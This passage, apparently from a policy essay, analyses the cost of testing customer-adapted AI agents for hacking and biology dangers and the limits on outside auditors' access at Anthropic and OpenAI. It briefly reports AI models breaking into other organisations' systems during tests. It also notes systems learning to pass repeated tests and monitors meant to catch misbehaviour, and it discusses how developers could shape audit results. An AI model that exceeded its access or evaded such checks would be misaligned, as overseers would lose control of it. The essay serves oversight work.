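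Each further gain also costs more than the last. AISI found that doubling the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points each time. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds four points, the next four points take another 20 million tokens, and the four after that another 40 million. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special technical skill to get this gain, so a criminal could pay for it.

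More computing doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than benchmarks usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarised long conversations so they could continue. The table shows the average gain over a typical published budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
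|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (an earlier set of maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The evidence is fairly clear for hacking, where all ten models that AISI ran on its 71 challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

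Several short runs can be a poor substitute for one long run, as in the EdgeBench experiment. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out whether an exploit worked, so a realistic hacking test should give the model the same feedback and enough tokens to use it.

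### A laboratory trial can't follow every agent

Computing budgets matter much less for a test that depends on people doing physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological work. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

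Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, but so few did that even a trial this large had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The standard formula for comparing two proportions suggests that a 90% chance would take roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

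The participants attended an average of about 37 sessions each, some 22,600 hours in all. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $566,000, not counting the laboratory, materials or staff. The trial was also soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the trial's 28th day, and the results appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Repeating the trial for each customer's agent is not feasible. At 77 novices per agent, testing 300 agents would take 23,100 novices, even if all the agents shared one comparison group. A developer could run such a trial once for a base model, or for one cultivated agent that its own experts had built. It could then use the result to interpret scores on cheaper tests, as the Forum suggests.

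### The bill for 300 agents

If the company with 100,000 hosted agents tests 300 of them with a suite as expensive as Epoch's, one round costs up to 300 × $20,400 = $6.12 million. The table gives the yearly cost for other sample sizes and testing intervals.

| Agents per round | One round | Twice a year | Every quarter | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.0m | $4.1m | $8.2m | $24.5m |
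| 300 | $6.1m | $12.2m | $24.5m | $73.4m |
| 3,000 | $61.2m | $122m | $245m | $734m |
| 25,900 | $528m | $1.06bn | $2.11bn | $6.34bn |

The last row shows how many agents the company would have to draw at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of ten cultivated agents.

Whether the company can afford these tests depends on what customers pay. If each pays $200 a month, the company takes in $240 million a year, and testing 300 agents every quarter uses about a tenth of that. Testing all 100,000 agents once would cost $2.04 billion, more than eight years' revenue. Epoch based its cost estimates on model providers' public prices, so a developer running the suite on its own computers would probably pay less.

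Computing is only part of the bill. Apart from the $6.12 million, the figures in the next table rest on invented prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Running the suite | 300 agents at $20,400 | $6.12m |
| Sealed test machines | 1.47 million hours at $0.50 | $0.73m |
| Checking the results | One expert day per agent at $1,000 | $0.30m |
| Ablations | Ten suspicious agents, three more versions of each | $0.61m |
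| Expert biology tests | Five experts for two weeks per agent at $1,000 a day | $15.00m |

A full round of tests would cost about $22.8 million, or $91 million a year if repeated every quarter. Most of that is for expert biology tests. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the biology tests would take 15,000 working days per round, and the company would need about 270 full-time experts to run them every quarter. Reserving these experts for the base model and a few cultivated agents would be more sensible and would cut the cost to about $7.8 million a round.

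The company would also need many sealed machines. The suite involves 20,400 attempts of up to 72 hours each, so finishing a round in two weeks could require running about 4,400 at once, all without internet access and, given the Hugging Face incident, without shared services.

Repeating each task can multiply the cost further. AISI and McFadyen's team ran each task five times, and doing this for all 300 agents would raise the computing bill to $30.6 million. The ablations in the table would reveal only large effects. Measuring how memory and scaffold interact can take about 1,600 runs, or $480,000 for one agent at $300 per run.

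### Falling prices and rising test costs

The price of AI models has fallen quickly, but testers have not saved much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and produced much more reasoning. The overall cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, cost thousands of dollars to run for some models.

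If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold.

The falling price also helps an operator less because people benefit from it mainly by moving to newer models that do the same work for less. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model. An operator that retests the same agents on the same rented model next year will therefore probably pay about the same. If it moves the agents to a cheaper model, it will be testing a different system.

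Cheaper computing also helps attackers, who can buy longer runs with the same money. Tests limited to 2.5 million tokens will therefore understate the danger more each year. A dollar limit, like Epoch's, avoids part of this problem because it buys more tokens as prices fall.

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan takes the strongest position on cost. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (slides updated February 2026), she says current evaluation methods are "too expensive to be deployed on a continual basis". This is clearly right for laboratory trials and expert tests of individual agents. It is less convincing for automated suites, since a quarterly sample of 300 would cost about $245 a year per customer, though the company can't afford to test every agent after every change.

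Like Barez, Chan warns that a system might learn to pass repeated tests, and she calls for fast evaluations that avoid this. She discusses, as one option, a probe that reads a model's internal activity while people use it. Such a probe can perform about as well as a separate language model at a fraction of the cost. She notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to systems that keep learning, and that they are probably not enough alone.

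Replacing test questions that have been solved is another running cost. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Epoch can leave out problems whose solutions a later model might have seen in training, but a suite that lost a quarter of its questions every two months would soon need experts to write new ones.

### Cheaper designs and what they miss

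The Forum says developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if a model scores close to a level of concern. Suppose this screen costs $500 per agent, the full suite costs $20,400, and 10% of agents need the full suite after the screen. The average cost per agent is then $500 + 0.1 × $20,400 = $2,540, so $6.12 million covers about 2,400 agents, compared with 300 if every agent takes the full suite.

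The company won't find dangers that the screen can't detect. If the screen catches half of the dangerous agents, a round that finds none limits their share to about 0.25%, compared with 1% for 300 full tests. The screen is the better choice if it catches more than about one in eight dangerous agents.

AISI's results suggest that a low-budget screen could miss nearly all agents that succeed only on long tasks. AISI lists forecasting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones as an open question. Cheap screens should work better when an agent has stored a more efficient procedure, because it may then need few tokens to solve a task that the base model could solve only with many. The company could check the screen by running the full suite on 50 agents that had passed it, for about $1 million.

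In sequential testing, the company checks the results as they arrive and stops once it has enough evidence to answer its question. If 5% of the agents are dangerous, it will find the first after 20 tests on average, at a cost of about $408,000. It can then stop and investigate, but it won't have a good estimate of how common dangerous agents are.

When no agent fails, this method saves nothing, because the company still needs all 300 clean tests to show that dangerous agents are rare. Stopping early within a suite also saves little. Astra's two solutions in the official Epoch run cost $218 and $247, both under the limit, which reduced the maximum bill by only $135. Abandoning attempts that seem stuck would save more, but agents sometimes succeed after long periods without progress. The company also has to set its stopping rule in advance, because checking results repeatedly and stopping at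 a convenient moment makes wrong conclusions more likely.

The company could sort agents by their skills, tools and kind of work, then test one from each group. Testing fifty groups this way would cost about $1 million. The results are reliable only if agents in the same group would behave alike, and a single short note can make them behave differently. A cultivated agent could also be grouped with the agents of a hundred ordinary security consultants because it looks much like them.

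Medical laboratories use another kind of grouping. They mix several blood samples and test them individually only if the mixture is positive. A company could similarly load the skills of ten agents into one test copy. If one agent in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the mixed copies will fail, and the company will need about 33 tests to cover 300 agents, costing roughly $670,000. But the mixed skills might interfere with one another and hide a dangerous one, or combine into an ability that none of the ten agents had. Mixing customers' private notes would also be hard to justify, so the method suits public skills better than memories.

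If an agent has gained one skill since its last full test, the company could run only the five tasks closest to that skill. This would cost up to $1,500 per agent, or $450,000 for 300 agents. A year with one full round and three partial ones would cost about $7.5 million, compared with $24.5 million for four full rounds.

The Frontier Model Forum says some developers are trying something similar during training. They test an unfinished model, then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. For a deployed agent, the company would also have to guess which tasks a change could affect. It would have to follow the same 300 agents all year, so it would learn nothing about the rest. A dangerous combination of an old note and a new skill could go unnoticed until the next full round.

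## Outside auditors' access to adapted systems

A company that can afford to test only some of its adapted agents has to choose which ones, and it would like reassuring results. An outside auditor could make that choice, or at least check it. For the company with 100,000 hosted agents, the auditor would need to pick the agents, obtain copies of their states, switch off the safeguards that hide what the agents can do, compare them with all the others, and publish the result. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access, but the terms they announced cover models and how the companies train and use them, not what customers' agents have accumulated.

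### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to another organisation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, letting them watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, describing it as "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent outside auditors.

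The companies then bargained over the terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published a list of principles asking assessors to give it time to fix problems they found before publishing them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

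### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic gave much deeper access to METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its February report. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

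Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

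OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and on the assessors' accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | The alignment assessment covers one selected run |
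| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of models' alignment | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027. It describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce calls this arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access.

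Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems right to conclude that the assessors are credible and their work is valuable, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September commitment.

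### What they could do with a customer's agent

METR's access at Anthropic is the deepest that either company has announced, but it excludes customer data. An agent's notes about a customer's servers, or about the customer's dislike of being asked for permission, are presumably customer data. METR could therefore examine the base model in great detail but could not select 300 of the 100,000 agents to test.

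METR may be able to get round this by asking to sample the memories of agents that Anthropic's own employees use, since those aren't customer data. OpenAI did something similar with its own employees' coding records. METR's sample would be narrow, but some Anthropic employees probably do the kind of technical work that would make an agent more dangerous.

METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI comes closest to real sampling. Within the selected training run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample the model's checkpoints, records of its work in training and tests, and monitoring records. If a company retrained a model on its users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, an auditor with the same access could choose which versions to test. This access would not help with memory stores, which are separate from the training run.

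Safeguards are easiest to switch off when they are programs outside the model, such as the classifiers that were off in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. Refusals are harder to remove because the model learned them in training. The auditor would need a version of the base model without that training, running on the customer's notes. A careful auditor would test the agent with both versions, because changing the model can affect how useful the notes are, as in Goyal and Ray's experiment. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so the problem of removing refusals may not have come up yet.

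To compare a sample with the full population, the auditor needs only totals, which the company could provide without revealing customers' private notes or anything else about any customer. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 agents have security tools, and the company hands over 300 agents that it calls representative. About 12 of the 300 should have security tools. If only two do, the auditor should be suspicious, because a random sample would include two or fewer only about once in 2,300 draws.

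Publication is the best developed of the five powers, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see the findings that aren't made public.

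### Tests before release, reviews of reports and audits by law

Until recently, outside testers often received a model's final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers earlier checkpoints. More time is a clear improvement, since METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack got only two days on site before OpenAI invited them back. But testers working before release can't choose adapted agents to test, because customers haven't adapted any yet.

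Under its policy, Anthropic aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports. For its threshold on automated research, it expects a review by at least one "disinterested" outside expert. A reviewer who received only the report could check whether the argument followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report formed part of a larger study, and Anthropic supplied a private version of the report along with extensive internal data. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They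 disagreed with it on another point, as they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The study concerned how fast Anthropic's models were improving and did not cover customers' agents.

Illinois's SB 315 makes independent audits mandatory every year from 2028 for the developers it covers. How useful these audits are for adapted agents will depend on what auditors can demand. If an auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own written safety policy, the auditor could finish without seeing any customer's agent, because a policy such as Anthropic's doesn't require the company to test them. A yearly audit is also infrequent for an agent that can rewrite its memory every night.

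### How a developer can shape results without lying

A developer influences an audit through what it keeps, samples and discloses, even if every statement it makes is true.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in its August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. This matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of progress as part of one test for whether it has crossed its automated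 research threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's estimate shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Its main result was that Anthropic's scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that chose which analysis to publish could report almost no speed-up or nearly a tripling without falsifying any data.

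A company that repeats a test can choose which result to publish. Suppose an agent's true success rate on exploit tasks is 42%, and the company's limit is 40%. On a test of 50 tasks, a single run will score below the limit about a third of the time by chance. If the company runs the test three times, there is about a 70% chance that at least one run will score below the limit, and the company could publish that run as a genuine result. An auditor can prevent this only by seeing the record of every run.

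The company can just as easily influence which agents the auditor samples. It might offer only agents whose owners gave consent, or leave out those that have been inactive for a month, and there are respectable reasons for either rule.

Decisions about what to keep may matter most, because an auditor can't recover a state that the company has deleted. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deleted its agents' June messages in good faith. A rule that deletes agent snapshots after 30 days would also leave auditors unable to recover them.

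The developer also chooses the auditor. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down. METR and Transluce take no payment for the assessments, though METR accepts free computing credits and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. This arrangement is better, but both groups still depend on the developer for future access.

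Small teams also limit what outside auditors can do. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," wrote Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, and Krell objected that banks get whole teams of inspectors. METR's team will have to leave most of the material unread, so whoever suggests where to look first will have a lot of influence.

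### Reasons for refusing, and technical replies

Developers have three serious reasons for keeping auditors away from adapted agents.

**Customers' confidentiality.** A law firm's agent may hold its clients' secrets, which the firm never agreed to show to an outside auditor such as METR. The auditor could send its tests to the developer, which would run them on its own machines and return only the scores, much as Microsoft keeps only a verdict on each fine-tuned model. But the developer might then see the questions and could train later models on them. Running the test in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that not even the machine's owner can look into, can protect both sides' secrets. The enclave can also produce a signed statement of which program ran. The auditor would still usually have to read an agent's notes to find out why it failed.

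Every outside auditor with access gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. In February, METR (2026) had reported that it uses six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Working on the developer's premises and laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces the risk further because the evidence doesn't have to leave the building.

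The strongest evidence about a risk can also be valuable to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and so increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes of a speed-up, but it would be much weaker for withholding the results of tests on adapted agents, because competitors would learn very little from the share of agents that failed.

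Signed logs address a different worry, that the developer might alter its records. Each night, the company could compute a hash of every agent's saved state. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes. The company would combine the 100,000 codes into one, sign it, and send it to the auditor, who would learn nothing about any customer from it. Three months later, the auditor would pick 300 agents at random, and the company would have to produce saved states that matched the codes. If the company had lost or altered 1% of all the saved states, the sample would include at least one of those about 95% of the time.

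A signature proves only that a record hasn't changed since the company signed it. It doesn't reveal agents the company left off the list, so the auditor should compare the number of agents listed with a figure the company has little reason to falsify, such as the number of customers it bills. The company could also influence an agent before the nightly copy, for example by telling it to clean up its memory. Nobody appears to have set up such a system for customers' agents.

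### Grades of assurance

Since auditors differ so much in what they can see, some people have proposed grading audits by how much confidence they justify. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Anthropic's three levels grade access and publication rights. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators.

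Grades of this kind could be defined for adapted agents, based on what an auditor can conclude when 300 agents pass. Like the earlier sampling calculations, the table assumes that the test catches every dangerous agent.

| What the auditor gets | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| The company's report | The argument holds if the company's data are right and complete |
| Scores for 300 agents the company chose | Those 300 agents passed |
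| 300 agents the auditor draws from the company's list | At most about 1% of the listed agents are dangerous |
| The same, with a signed list checked against billing records | At most about 1% of all hosted agents are dangerous |

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She would rather companies made the evidence public. Her objection is strongest for loss of control, the risk she writes about. But a company could already make a checkable claim about adapted agents, for example that on 1 December no more than 1% of its hosted agents solved over 40% of a named set of exploit tasks. An auditor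 with the access in the last row of the table could test that claim.

### When the developer holds no copy

No level of assurance helps if the developer has nothing to give the auditor. This is true of OpenClaw agents, which run on their owners' computers, and of customers with zero-retention agreements. Even when the company hosts the agent, it may have the agent's notes but not the customer's servers and tools, and an auditor who can't see those can't tell what the agent can access.

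A law could require developers to keep copies of adapted agents, but that would take away the privacy that zero-retention customers pay for, and it would not apply to an owner who runs an open model at home. Without a copy, an auditor can examine only what the developer did in advance. If the developer built cultivated agents to estimate the worst case, the auditor can ask how many it built, how long its experts worked on them and which public skills they used. The auditor can then build a few more to see whether they score higher.
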